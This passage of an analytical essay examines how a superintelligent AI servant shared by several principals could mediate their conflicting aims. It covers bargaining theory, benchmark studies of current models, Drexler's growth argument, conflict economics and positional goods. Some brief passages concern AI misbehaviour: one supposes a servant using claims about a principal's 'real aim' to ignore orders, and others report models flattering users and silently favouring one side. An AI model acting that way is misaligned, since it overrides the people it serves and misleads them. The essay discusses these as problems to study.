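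Losing these gains may not matter much. Sharing the cake gives the two principals 20 each, a total of 40, while the bet gives one of them 30 and the other 0. Each expected 27 from the bet only because at least one of them was badly wrong about the cake's color. A servant that already knew the color and arranged the bet anyway would knowingly be letting one of its principals lose.

The loser of the bet might also object afterwards. Bob, who has just seen a red cake, would now do better if he could order the robot to cut it in half. Critch and Russell note that the bet helps only if the principals are still willing to uphold the contract after learning the result. A later section, on power over the servant, discusses whether a servant could hold Bob to the deal.

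### Principals who hide their aims

All these methods require the servant to know what the principals want, but principals may have reasons not to tell it. Follett describes a wage dispute in Massachusetts where the lowest-paid women earned about $8 or $9 a week and their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could have expected such a large rise all at once, so the employers couldn't tell what the women really thought they should get. Follett's first rule was that everyone should be open about what they wanted. But people sometimes hide their motives, as she recognised, and sometimes don't know them.

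Honesty is difficult in the quarry and harbour example because Alice and Bob can each gain by lying if the other is honest. Suppose the servant divides the quarry and the harbour to give them equal scores, as high as possible, based on the values they report. If both are honest, each gets 8. If only Alice lies, claiming to value the quarry and the harbour at 5 each, the servant calculates that the quarry alone would give her a lower score than Bob, so it gives her nearly a quarter of the harbour as well. Her true payoff rises to about 8.5 and Bob's falls to about 6.2. If Bob tells the same lie, their reported priorities are identical and the servant finds no reason for them to trade. It might then share everything equally, which gives each of them a true payoff of 5.

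The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no procedure can fully solve this problem. Suppose Alice might sell Bob her boat. Each privately knows what the boat is worth to them, and neither can be sure in advance that a sale would benefit both. Then no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever Bob values the boat more than Alice does, while also keeping both willing to take part, giving neither a reason to lie and needing no outside money.

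If each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best procedure makes the sale only when the boat is worth at least $25 more to Bob than to Alice. If it is worth $40 to her and $60 to him, the sale falls through, although both would have gained at a price of $50. Private information can therefore prevent worthwhile sales, but the procedure still captures about 84% of the possible gains because the sales it misses are the least valuable ones.

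A superintelligence might get around the theorem, which applies only to procedures that rely entirely on what people choose to reveal about their wants. It might infer what the boat is worth to Alice from how often she sails it, though she may not want a servant that watches her so closely or tells Bob what it finds. An outside subsidy would also help, since it can pay people enough to make honesty worthwhile. A very productive servant could easily afford such a subsidy for a boat, although in the valley the money could otherwise have bought something else for Alice and Bob.

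### When serving the aim means disobeying the order

If Alice says "open this window" and the servant opens another one, it has disobeyed her, even if she is delighted. We assumed that the servant carries out any order it can, and only Bob's objection stopped it from opening the window she chose. Finding an option that suits both of them therefore requires a looser kind of obedience, in which the servant treats an order as evidence of what Alice wants.

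The servant could misunderstand its principals' aims. Suppose it is 90% sure that it has understood each principal's aim, and the chances of error are independent. The chance that it has understood every aim is then 81% with two principals and only 35% with ten. A superintelligence should guess much better than that, but some people haven't decided what they want, so there may be nothing definite for it to guess. A servant could also use Follett's point about unconscious motives to justify ignoring almost any order from Alice, by claiming to know her real aim better than she does.

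The servant could instead tell Alice that the window in the next room would give her just as much air and ask whether she will withdraw her order. If she agrees, it serves her aim without disobeying her. But asking also gives her a chance to bargain. Once she knows that Bob is eager to avoid the wind, she might accept the other window only if he also lends her his coat.

That kind of bargaining is possible because, as with the cake, the Pareto frontier doesn't determine who gets what. Suppose Alice still values the quarry at 8 and the harbour at 2, but Bob values the quarry at 4 and the harbour at 6. If Alice gets the quarry and Bob the harbour, their payoffs are 8 and 6, the highest total available. If Bob also gets a sixth of the quarry, their payoffs are about 6.7 each, the highest equal payoffs available. Both arrangements are on the frontier and give each of them more than the 5 they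 would get from sharing everything equally, but Alice will prefer the first and Bob the second.

### What current models do

Today's models are far from superintelligent, but researchers have tested them on several of the skills involved. One is noticing that instructions conflict and telling the user. For *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 100 writing and planning tasks and added requirements that contradicted existing ones, such as asking for an email of exactly five sentences and then for at least ten. When they asked models directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms.

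The models mentioned conflicts much less often when they were simply given a task. When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned them most often, but in only 45% of cases. When requirements conflicted, models tended to follow the later one, so if Alice and Bob shared a servant that did this, each would try to give the last instruction.

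He and colleagues then told the models to look for conflicts and ask for clarification. GPT-4o stayed silent about only 4% of conflicts, but it also asked for clarification on 40% of instructions that had no conflict. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Models also often fail to mention a conflict when neither side has priority. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, told five small and medium-sized models to play two opposed characters at once, such as a buyer and a seller, and gave neither priority. When asked directly, the models said 72% of the time that the two roles were incompatible, but they said so in only 22% of ordinary answers. They took one side in 45% of answers, compromised in 30%, dealt with the roles separately in 23% and refused in 2%.

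Even among the compromises, just over a third leaned towards one character, and when the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer. Lee and colleagues used invented characters in a single prompt rather than real people who could object. Still, a shared servant that favoured one side in this way would be choosing a point on the frontier without telling Alice and Bob.

Muses-Bench, which Yang and colleagues used to test models on conflicting workplace instructions, also includes a task closer to finding a joint option. A model has to schedule a meeting at a time that suits every required participant, and may have to ask people when they are free. The benchmark also tests whether models keep confidential information from unauthorised people while still helping those who are authorised to see it. Confidentiality matters for a shared servant because Alice may not tell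 it her real priorities if she expects it to tell Bob. The table gives the scores of five of the 26 models.

| Model | Successful meetings (%) | Protecting private information (%) | Helping authorised users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 80.1 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.1 | 97.6 | 74.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.4 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.5 | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.0 | 82.2 | 59.2 |

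GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked anything, but often failed to help people entitled to the information. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful but less discreet, and its privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round of conversation to 91.1% in the tenth. GLM-5.3 scored highest at arranging meetings but still failed to arrange a fifth of them. It succeeded 85.2% of the time when participants gave their full availability at the start and 75.0% when they gave only part of it.

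Yang and colleagues also ran a version in which one organiser answered for everybody, using the same calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in all four models they tried, though these were older. The constraints hadn't changed, so much of the difficulty must come from keeping track of several people, which it seems greater capability could fix. The absolute scores are less informative because they also depend on the model that plays the participants, and using a weaker one lowered success by 3 to 28 points.

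Results on trading across issues are mixed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had pairs of models negotiate over five issues with five possible settings each. The models had different priorities on two issues, opposite interests on a third, and the same preferred setting on a fourth. The pairs reached agreement in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, but only 0.7% of those deals were on the Pareto frontier, and the average deal wasted 20.5% of the available value. In 76.6% of deals, the models failed to choose the setting they both wanted on the fourth issue.

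A package picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on that shared issue. The models seem to have had trouble working out what their partners cared about. They identified a partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing, and tended to assume that the partner's priorities resembled their own. Deals were almost as wasteful when Li and colleagues told the models to describe their priorities truthfully, so deception wasn't the main cause.

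Other researchers report much better results. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between buyers and suppliers with private information, the most capable models lost only 1.11 percentage points of efficiency and never failed to make a deal. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* likewise found several negotiated contracts on or very near the exact frontier when the outcomes involved no chance. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but language models clearly don't always bargain poorly. Bargaining style may matter as well as skill. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), models differed most distinctively in how aggressive their opening offers were.

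In all three settings, models bargain with each other, while Alice and Bob would share one servant that hears from both. If it knew their true values, it could check all 3,125 packages in the five-issue game in an instant and would never miss the setting that both wanted. Experiments with mediators come closer to this arrangement. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller arguing with an AI buyer over a refund, bad reviews and apologies. Some had a GPT-5 mediator, some an untrained human mediator and some no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most.

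The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, while the human mediators did so at 7%. When the two sides had different priorities, the disputes it mediated tended to produce higher combined payoffs, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The parties walked away from 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58% with a human and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Knowing what both sides want evidently doesn't guarantee that they will accept a deal, even when a good one exists.

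A real mediator first has to find out what people want. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) had 38 students prepare for a dispute with imaginary roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. About half talked to a system built on GPT-4o and the rest to professional mediators. The system's estimates of the students' preferences had 36% less error than the professionals'. But the system agreed with students about twice as often as the professionals did, and the students who talked to it afterwards rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who talked to a human rated them as less important. Bergen and Kraus later cut the system's flattery to human levels by rewriting its instructions. The sample is small, but the result suggests a servant could make a conflict harder to resolve just by asking about it too sympathetically.

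## Whether a larger total ends the contest over shares

Alice and Bob each want most of the valley's income. No mediator can give both of them most of it, but a capable enough servant could make the income a thousand times larger. Drexler argues that this prospect would give them little reason to fight over shares. That depends on how much each still wants the other's part, and on what each would risk by trying to take it.

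### Half of a thousandfold total

In the 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler compares sharing a larger total reasonably evenly with one party taking 90% of it. Drexler measures the worth of wealth by its logarithm, so we can count gains in doublings. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

Alice and Bob each hold 0.5 of a present total of 1. If the total grows to 1,000 and Alice takes half, she has 500, which is 1,000 times what she started with, a gain of log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 doublings. If she takes 90%, she has 900, which is 1,800 times what she started with, a gain of about 10.81 doublings. The table gives the gains in doublings for three rates of growth.

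| Growth of the total | Alice takes half | Alice takes 90% | Bob is left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.58 | 1.43 | −1.74 |
| 10-fold | 3.32 | 4.17 | 1.00 |
| 1,000-fold | 9.97 | 10.81 | 7.64 |

Taking 90% instead of half adds log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 doublings, in every row, because the size of the total cancels out. By this measure, then, growth doesn't reduce what Alice gains by taking more than half. Even taking everything would add only one doubling to an equal share.

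If Alice takes 90% of the total, Bob ends up better off than before only if the total has grown more than fivefold. If it has grown 1.5-fold, he is left with less than a third of what he had. Growth also increases what Alice gets by sharing, and so what she stands to lose if she tries to take more and fails.

### What a failed grab forfeits

Drexler's talk points out that greed brings risk, because other parties will resist. Suppose Alice's attempt to take 90% fails with probability *p*, and that failure leaves her with the 0.5 she has today, a gain of zero. If the total grows by a factor *G*, sharing gives her log₂ *G* doublings and grabbing gives her (1 − *p*) × log₂ 1.8*G* on average. The two are equal when

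*p* = log₂ 1.8 / log₂ 1.8*G*.

This is Alice's break-even risk, the chance of failure above which she does better by sharing. With 1.5-fold growth it is 59%, so a grab that fails more often than not could still be worth trying. With thousandfold growth it is 7.8%. For a smaller grab with the same growth, taking 60% instead of half, it is 2.6%. This supports Drexler's claim that great growth makes it less important for the parties to agree on exactly what is fair.

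The result depends heavily on what happens when a grab fails. If the loser gets a tenth of the enlarged total instead of going back to 0.5, Alice's break-even risk is about 27% whether the total grows 1.5-fold or a millionfold, because she shares in the growth even if she loses. If failure instead leaves her with a thousandth of what she has today, the break-even risk is 7.4% with 1.5-fold growth and 4.1% with thousandfold growth, so most of the deterrence comes from the fear of ruin and would exist without any growth. Growth makes a large difference only when Alice would lose the growth itself if her grab failed.

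The figures also assume that Alice and Bob start as equals. If Bob held 1% of the total and expected to keep 1% of the new one, thousandfold growth would give him the same 9.97 doublings, but taking 90% would add another 6.49. His break-even risk would be 39%. Drexler expects the poor to accept a future in which everyone is vastly richer but relative wealth stays the same, and many might. But by this measure they would have much more reason than the rich to gamble on a different division, though they might also be less likely to win.

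### One large step or many small ones

Drexler doesn't think the logarithm is quite right either. In a footnote to the 2024 article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he imagines someone who has $100,000 a year to spend. He compares the difference between staying at $100,000 and rising to $200,000 with the difference between getting $100 million and getting $200 million. A logarithm gives the two differences equal value, but Drexler expects most people to care far more about the first. How much a doubling matters seems to depend on how much people have when they consider it.

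The case for sharing is stronger if each doubling, counted from what Alice has today, is worth half as much to her as the one before. Her break-even risk with thousandfold growth then drops from 7.8% to about 0.04%, or one chance in 2,250. With 1.5-fold growth it is still 47%.

In the same footnote, Drexler stresses that the argument requires the parties to face what is in effect a single decision about the whole expansion. At 3.5% a year, roughly the usual pace of world growth, a 50% increase takes about 12 years and a thousandfold increase about 200. If Alice and Bob experienced the thousandfold increase as 17 separate increases of 50%, and got used to each before the next began, they would face the 59% figure 17 times. A superintelligence might compress the expansion into a period they could plan for, but they would still have to believe in it beforehand, which is why Drexler wants governments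 to discuss such futures early.

### Wants that run out and wants that don't

A want is satiable if a limited amount of resources satisfies it almost fully. It is linear if each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last. A want falls between the two if each doubling of resources is worth the same, since more is always better but each unit adds less than the one before.

If Alice's wants are satiable, Drexler's conclusion follows easily. Say she wants ten times what she has now and has no use for more. After thousandfold growth, she needs only 0.5% of the total. An equal share gives her a hundred times as much as she can use, so she has no reason to take any risk to get 90%.

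If her wants are linear, growth helps much less. She gains 499.5 from half of the thousandfold total and 899.5 from 90% of it, so her break-even risk is 400 / 899.5, or about 44%. It was 71% with 1.5-fold growth, and it never falls below 44% however large the total becomes. This is because what she owned at the start soon becomes negligible, so she is comparing a certain 50% with a chance at 90%, and the gamble is justified if that chance is at least five in nine.

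Some of the new wealth may not need dividing. Drexler mentions information goods, which one person can use without leaving less for another. If the servant designs a vaccine, Alice and Bob can both have the whole design. But information goods don't satisfy a linear want for stars or land, which must still be divided.

### Tiny shares that are large enough

Bostrom and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from abundance. They ask that a wide range of satiable values be fulfilled once this takes a minute fraction of all resources, provided that people object to those values only because of the resources they would take. They call this epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for very small quantities. After thousandfold growth, a tenth of one percent of the total equals everything that Alice and Bob together owned before.

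Bostrom and colleagues' main illustration is a basic income of $40,000 a year, which would take 5% of world output once that output reached about $6 quadrillion. In 2017, 5% of world output would have paid each person only about $530 a year. They cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that an economy run by emulated human brains could double every year or even every month. At those rates, output would reach the required level in roughly six years or six months.

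They also imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everybody in the world an excellent life. For a poor state, giving 0.1% achieves little more than giving nothing. For the very rich one, the difference between nothing and 0.1% could matter more than the difference between 0.1% and 10%. They conclude that in such a rich world, the most important thing would be to ensure some generosity, rather than to raise its average level.

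Their case is partly moral. Someone who is unsure which values are correct could satisfy many of them while giving up very little, and most people feel some duty to be charitable or at least, in their words, to "not be a complete jerk". There are also two ways this could happen. Many parties with different values could each keep some influence, or one very powerful party could happen to be generous. Shared command of a servant helps with the first. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Alice cares at least slightly about the valley's otters, and an independent 80% chance that Bob does. The chance that at least one does is 96%. If the other principal objects only to the resources used, the otters will probably get their river bank.

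That wouldn't help if Bob wanted the otters gone. A principal with linear wants may also object to giving up even a tiny share of the resources. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the resources humanity could eventually reach would support about 10³⁵ human lives. If Alice wants as many happy lives as possible, giving up a tenth of one percent of those resources means giving up 10³² lives. She could still agree, out of fairness or in exchange for something, but she wouldn't consider the loss trivial.

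### Hume, Marx and Cohen on plenty

In *Of Justice*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined a world where nature supplied everyone with everything they could want, without any work or uncertainty. He thought nobody there would need property or rules about dividing things, so justice would serve no purpose. The nearest examples were air and water, which people left in common because there was enough for all.

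Hume's conclusion follows if people have all they want. But the servant would have to keep supply ahead of wants, and growth can create new shortages. The air was free for all in Hume's day, but governments now bargain over how much carbon dioxide each country may emit. Plenty also would not settle a contest over positional goods, which people value partly because others have less of them.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen found a similar reliance on abundance in Karl Marx. In Cohen's reading, Marx expected communism to produce so much that people could take what they needed without settling who deserved what. Cohen called this a technological fix and thought it far too optimistic, given the limits of the planet. Without that abundance, socialists would need principles for sharing scarce goods, and Marx had given them little help in finding any.

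Other readers think Cohen has misread Marx. They say that Marx needed only a fairly high level of production, together with people who found fulfilment in useful work and were content to take according to their needs. On this reading, the contest over shares ends mainly because people's motives change. A servant could therefore try to produce so much that sharing rules became unnecessary, as Cohen's reading suggests, or it could produce plenty for people who had already stopped wanting as much as possible. A superintelligence makes the first task look more feasible than it did to Cohen, but only if people's wants have a limit.

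### What people want once they are rich

Forethought gives a reason to think that as people get richer, they will spend a larger share of their money on wants that are hard to satisfy. People satisfy their most pressing wants first. As further spending on those achieves less, they turn to the wants that take longest to satisfy. Optimists hope that these are altruistic, since there are always more people to help. Forethought accepts that this will probably shift some spending towards altruism, but points out that selfish wants can be linear too. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies or build ever more shrines to their own image.

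Suppose Alice wants both comfort and monuments to her grandfather, and her wealth today is one unit. When she spends *c* units on comfort, a little more spending on it is worth 1/*c* per unit to her, while spending on monuments is always worth 1/100 per unit. She therefore spends her first 100 units on comfort and the rest on monuments. With 50 times her current wealth, she would build no monuments. With 200 times, she would spend half her money on them, and with 1,000 times, 90%.

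Her break-even risk for taking 90% of the total then first falls and later rises. It is 59% when the total grows 1.5-fold and 13% when it grows 50-fold, the same as if she counted only in doublings. It rises to 37% with thousandfold growth, and with further growth it approaches the 44% of someone whose wants are entirely linear. For a person like this, moderate growth therefore promotes peace more than enormous growth does.

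Alice's spending today gives no sign of the monuments, so she would look like someone with ordinary, satiable wants. This is a problem for any forecast based on how people behave at present incomes, including optimistic forecasts that most people would be content with a comfortable life. Her case doesn't show that most people have linear wants that would emerge at higher incomes, and some may run out of things they care to buy.

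Forethought uses billionaires' giving as evidence about generosity. It puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion. If this earns 5% a year after inflation, they could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. Forethought takes this as a weak sign that even vast wealth won't lead people to spend most of it on others. The 6% figure is more encouraging for epsilon-magnanimity, which needs only a small fraction. If the owners of a $6 quadrillion economy gave 6% of its output to everyone else as income, they would more than cover the $40,000 each. But today's philanthropists spend their money on many other things, including art museums and university buildings.

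The timing of a deal may also matter. Forethought notes that if people like Alice bargained before becoming rich, a deal that secured their comforts might give them most of what they wanted. If they bargained afterwards, they would already have those comforts and would be bargaining only over wants that are hard to satisfy. Bostrom and colleagues add a second reason to settle early. Before anyone knows who will build advanced AI, most people would gain from an agreement to share the proceeds, much as they gain from insurance. An even chance of getting 90% or 10% of the thousandfold total is worth 9.23 doublings to Alice, while a certain half is worth 9.97. Once she knew she would get the 90%, she would have no selfish reason to sign.

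### When growth reaches its limit

Growth must also stop somewhere, but the limit matters only to people whose wants are unlimited. Humanity might eventually reach 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars, which is between 125 million and 12.5 billion for each of today's eight billion people.

Growth would reach the limit sooner than one might expect from such large numbers. Starting from a single star, 60 to 66 doublings would use up the entire supply. At the past century's pace of about 35 years per doubling, that would take 2,100 to 2,300 years. In practice it would take far longer, because most of those stars are in other galaxies and nothing can travel faster than light. A better servant could use each star more efficiently, but physics presumably limits that too.

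Drexler's argument weakens as expansion approaches its limit. Sharing was attractive because a failed grab would forfeit an enormous expansion still to come. Once expansion ends, Alice holds half of everything, and only a risk to what she already owns can deter her from trying to take the rest. She would be deterred by a war that might destroy nearly all of her wealth, but not by a quarrel she could lose and still keep her half.

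### Contests that grow with the prize

So far Alice has had to choose between sharing and one large gamble. The economist Gordon Tullock modelled a different kind of struggle, in which each side can spend a little more to improve its chances a little. Suppose Alice and Bob compete for a prize worth *V*. Alice spends *a* and Bob spends *b*, on lawyers, lobbyists or soldiers, and neither gets the money back. Alice wins with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*), so on average she gains

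*V* × *a* / (*a* + *b*) − *a*.

She keeps spending until one more dollar adds only one dollar to her expected winnings, which happens when *V* × *b* / (*a* + *b*)² = 1. Bob does the same. Their positions are identical, so they spend equal amounts, and setting *a* = *b* in the equation gives *a* = *V*/4.

Two equal rivals for a $100 prize each spend $25. Together they use up half the prize, so each can expect to gain only $25, whereas splitting it would have given each $50. Spending rises in proportion to the prize, so for $100,000 each spends $25,000. More rivals waste a larger share, and ten equal rivals would together spend 90% of the prize.

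This can happen even if Alice and Bob don't value every dollar equally. Suppose the spending buys a share of the prize instead of a chance at all of it, and comes out of what each side receives. Alice will then want to have as much left over as possible, whether she values wealth in doublings or in dollars, so she still spends a quarter of the total. With a total of 1,000, she and Bob would each end up with 250 instead of 500. That is still 500 times what they have now, and only one doubling short of the 9.97 they would have gained without the contest. Drexler could fairly call it a good outcome for both, even though they spent half the total fighting over it.

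In the first model, Alice might lose all the growth by grabbing for 90%, while in Tullock's contest she can press for a slightly larger share without endangering the rest. Much of ordinary politics seems closer to Tullock's contest. Departments compete for budgets and regions for public works every year, without expecting to lose everything if they ask for too much.

Peace is possible if the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' spending, rather than on the ratio as in Tullock's rule. If the prize is also small enough, neither side gains by spending first. Growth can end this peace by making the prize large enough to justify spending the first dollar. Alice and Bob would do better if the servant divided everything equally and ignored whatever either of them spent to influence it, but each would still prefer a servant that ignored only the other's spending.

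### Coffee and oil in Colombia

The cost of fighting can grow along with the prize. Suppose Alice and Bob compete for a prize worth *V* by spending their own time, and each could earn *w* an hour in other work. In Tullock's model, each spends *V*/(4*w*) hours fighting. If the prize and the wage both grow a thousandfold, the number of hours stays the same. They fight less if only the wage grows and more if only the prize grows.

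Evidence from Colombia's civil war fits this pattern. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) compared more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005, using changes in world prices for the goods each one produced. Coffee takes much more labour to produce than oil. The price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003, and coffee-growing municipalities then had 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more war deaths, compared with other places. The price of oil rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks in the oil municipalities increased by an extra 14%.

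A fall in coffee income therefore increased violence, and so did a rise in oil income. Dube and Vargas explain the first by opportunity cost, meaning what a person gives up by fighting. Wages and working hours fell in the coffee regions, so a farm worker gave up less by joining an armed group. They call the second a rapacity effect. Oil brought more revenue to local governments, which gave armed groups more to seize. Kidnappings of politicians and other leaders also rose in the oil regions. Of six other products, sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, while coal and gold followed the same pattern as oil.

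Dube and Vargas used satellite images to check whether violence from the drug trade could explain the coffee result, since farmers who gave up on coffee might have switched to coca, the plant used to make cocaine. They found that the fall in coffee prices hadn't led coffee regions to plant more coca than other places.

Dube and Vargas (2008), in an earlier draft with the same title, describe how the seizing worked. Paramilitaries drilled so many holes in the country's main oil pipeline that people nicknamed it the flute. The mayors of six oil towns gave one group control of more than half of their budgets. The theory in the draft comes from a model by the economists Ernesto Dal Bó and Pedro Dal Bó. In the model, workers choose between an honest job and a gang that steals part of everyone's income, and they move between the two until both pay equally well.

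Suppose workers in a valley earn 1,000 in total and the owners of an oil well earn 500. A gang of a given size steals a fixed fraction of the combined 1,500. If wages double, there is 67% more to steal, but an honest job pays 100% more, so some of the gang go back to work. If oil income doubles instead, there is 33% more to steal and wages are no higher, so the gang grows. If both double, stealing and working each pay twice as much, so nobody has a reason to switch. In this model, growth that raises all incomes by the same proportion does not change the amount of conflict.

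The Colombian findings hold up fairly well elsewhere. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin combined 46 natural experiments on prices and armed conflict in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (2021). On average, price changes made no difference to the likelihood of conflict, but the effects varied by commodity. Higher prices for labour-intensive crops reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that people dig by hand and can easily steal increased it. These minerals take a lot of labour to extract, so how easily someone can seize a product seems to matter as well as how many workers it employs.

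The effect of farm incomes may also depend on who is recruiting. Nelson (2023) studied two Colombian rebel groups separately and found that changes in coffee income affected only the stronger group's violence.

### Whether AI wealth would be more like oil

Wealth made by a superintelligence looks more like oil than coffee. Bostrom and colleagues note that wages are distributed more evenly than income from capital, such as profits and rents, and that an AI able to replace human labour could greatly increase the share going to capital. If the servant does all the work in the valley and raises total income a thousandfold, from 1,500 to 1.5 million, wages fall to zero. People can then compete for a vast income without giving up any wages to do so.

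The comparison isn't exact. Farm wages mattered in Colombia because armed groups had to recruit people. A servant that can run a farm can probably also run an army, so wages might not affect a fight between principals who had such servants. AI wealth would also be harder for outsiders to steal than oil if the servant obeyed only Alice and Bob. The serious contest would be over who commands the servant, because its commander could direct the whole income.

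AI wealth may also be easier to destroy than oil. Oil stays in the ground during a war, and the winner can pump it afterward. An economy that depends on power stations, factories and data centres could suffer badly in a fight. If both principals expect a fight to wreck it, Drexler's case applies, and a failed grab forfeits the growth. But if the winner would inherit everything intact, the wealth is a prize like an oil field, only much larger.

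The prices in these experiments also changed far less than Drexler's argument requires. A rise of 137% is about one and a quarter doublings, while thousandfold growth is nearly ten. Colombia's farm workers were also poor enough that a fall in coffee prices could threaten their livelihood, whereas people whose basic needs the servant had met might not join an armed group for any wage. Nobody has observed a society that became a thousand times richer within a few years, so the evidence can show the direction of each effect but not which would be larger at that scale.

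How the principals share out the income could affect the balance. Suppose they pay everyone in the valley the $40,000 a year that Bostrom and colleagues describe. If the payments are unconditional, a raider gives up none of the money by raiding, though he has less need to raid. If the payments stop for anyone who takes up arms, fighting means giving up income, as it did for people who could earn a wage farming coffee. Alice and Bob could make a similar arrangement, with the servant withholding the new wealth from whichever of them tried to seize the other's share. This would work only if neither could order the servant to make an exception.

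## Rank and status

Thousandfold growth would make both Alice and Bob rich. But if each orders the servant to make them the wealthiest person in the valley, no amount of growth will let it obey both. People also want their child to be the cleverest in the school or their town to be the most admired on the river, and growth does much less to satisfy these desires than to satisfy a desire for money to spend.

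### Goods that depend on position

In *De Cive* (1642), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote of glory that "if all men have it, no man hath it", since it consists in comparison. In the 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished needs we feel whatever other people have from those we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above others. He thought that growth might satisfy the first kind within a century, but that the second might be insatiable, because as the general level rises, people need more to stand above it.

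Fred Hirsch, another economist, coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argued that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for social distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. Hirsch never defined the term precisely, and later writers have used it in different ways. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs his original meaning as scarce goods whose supply, at least for some time, can't grow or can barely grow without a loss of quality. That includes a stretch of seashore, which people would enjoy even if they never compared it with anyone else's. The economist Robert Frank uses the term for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of their kind, such as a smart suit. The two meanings overlap at the top of any ranking, because only one suit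 can be the best. This section is about comparison, and a later one covers land and unique objects.

Competition for such goods tends to waste effort. Suppose the valley has one harbourmaster and gives the job to the best-qualified applicant. If everyone studies for four years instead of two, the ablest applicant probably still gets it, and all of them have lost two years. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

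### The arithmetic of rank

The ranks of *n* people are the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. If we write the list out and pair it with the same list in reverse, each of the *n* pairs adds up to *n* + 1. Two copies of the list therefore total *n*(*n* + 1), and one copy totals

*n*(*n* + 1)/2.

Alice's and Bob's ranks add up to 3, and the ranks of five principals add up to 15. The servant can change who holds which rank but not the total, so nobody can move up unless somebody else moves down. This makes competition for rank strictly zero-sum. Tyssedal points out that competition for positional goods in Hirsch's sense is only roughly zero-sum, since a pleasant suburb usually has room for a few more houses.

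Ties complicate this slightly. If Alice and Bob tie and each gets the average rank of 1½, the total is still 3. But we could also rank both first. A tie can then satisfy two principals who only want nobody above them, but no outcome can satisfy two who each want the other below them.

Some people care how far ahead or behind they are, as well as who is ahead. *Wage inequality, labor income taxes, and the notion of social status* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2019) distinguishes status that depends only on rank from status that also depends on how incomes are spread. If Alice values every dollar by which she leads Bob, and he values every dollar by which he leads her, their leads always add up to zero. The servant can at least keep the gap small, so that whoever is behind loses little. If only rank counts, a small gap doesn't help, because a lead of one dollar gives as much status as a lead of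 a thousand.

A fixed total of ranks doesn't rule out a bargain. Suppose Alice and Bob have 500 units of wealth each, and both want their own statue at the head of the main square. Measuring wealth in doublings again, the place of honour is worth three doublings to Alice and one to Bob. If they toss a coin for it, Alice can expect 1½ doublings and Bob can expect half a doubling. If Alice instead takes the place and pays Bob between about 207 and 323 units, both do better than with the coin. But if Bob also values the place at three doublings, he needs about 914 units to give up his chance, and Alice will still pay no more than 323. Money can settle a contest for rank when one side cares much less about it, unless the ranking is by wealth, because any payment from Alice would make her poorer and Bob richer.

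### What first place is worth to the rich

Suppose being first is worth three doublings to Alice, and she has a fortune of *W*. The largest fraction *f* that she would give up to be first satisfies

log₂((1 − *f*)*W*) + 3 = log₂ *W*.

*W* cancels out, leaving 1 − *f* = 1/8, so she would give up seven eighths of a fortune of any size.

Other kinds of wants give different results. In the table, the second Alice values each doubling of her wealth equally up to ten units and has no use for more. The third values every unit equally, and first place is worth seven eighths of a unit to her, so all three would give up that much for first place when they own one unit.

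| Alice's wants | Share given up with 1 unit | With 10 units | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is worth the same | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| No use for more than 10 units | 87.5% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| Each unit is worth the same | 87.5% | 8.75% | 0.09% |

People with limited material wants are the easiest to please in contests over shares of resources, because they soon have all they can use, but they become the fiercest competitors in contests over rank, because they have nothing better to spend a fortune on. Someone who wants ever more galaxies hesitates to waste them on outranking a neighbour. If a servant satisfied everyone's material wants, its principals' remaining disputes might therefore be mostly about rank.

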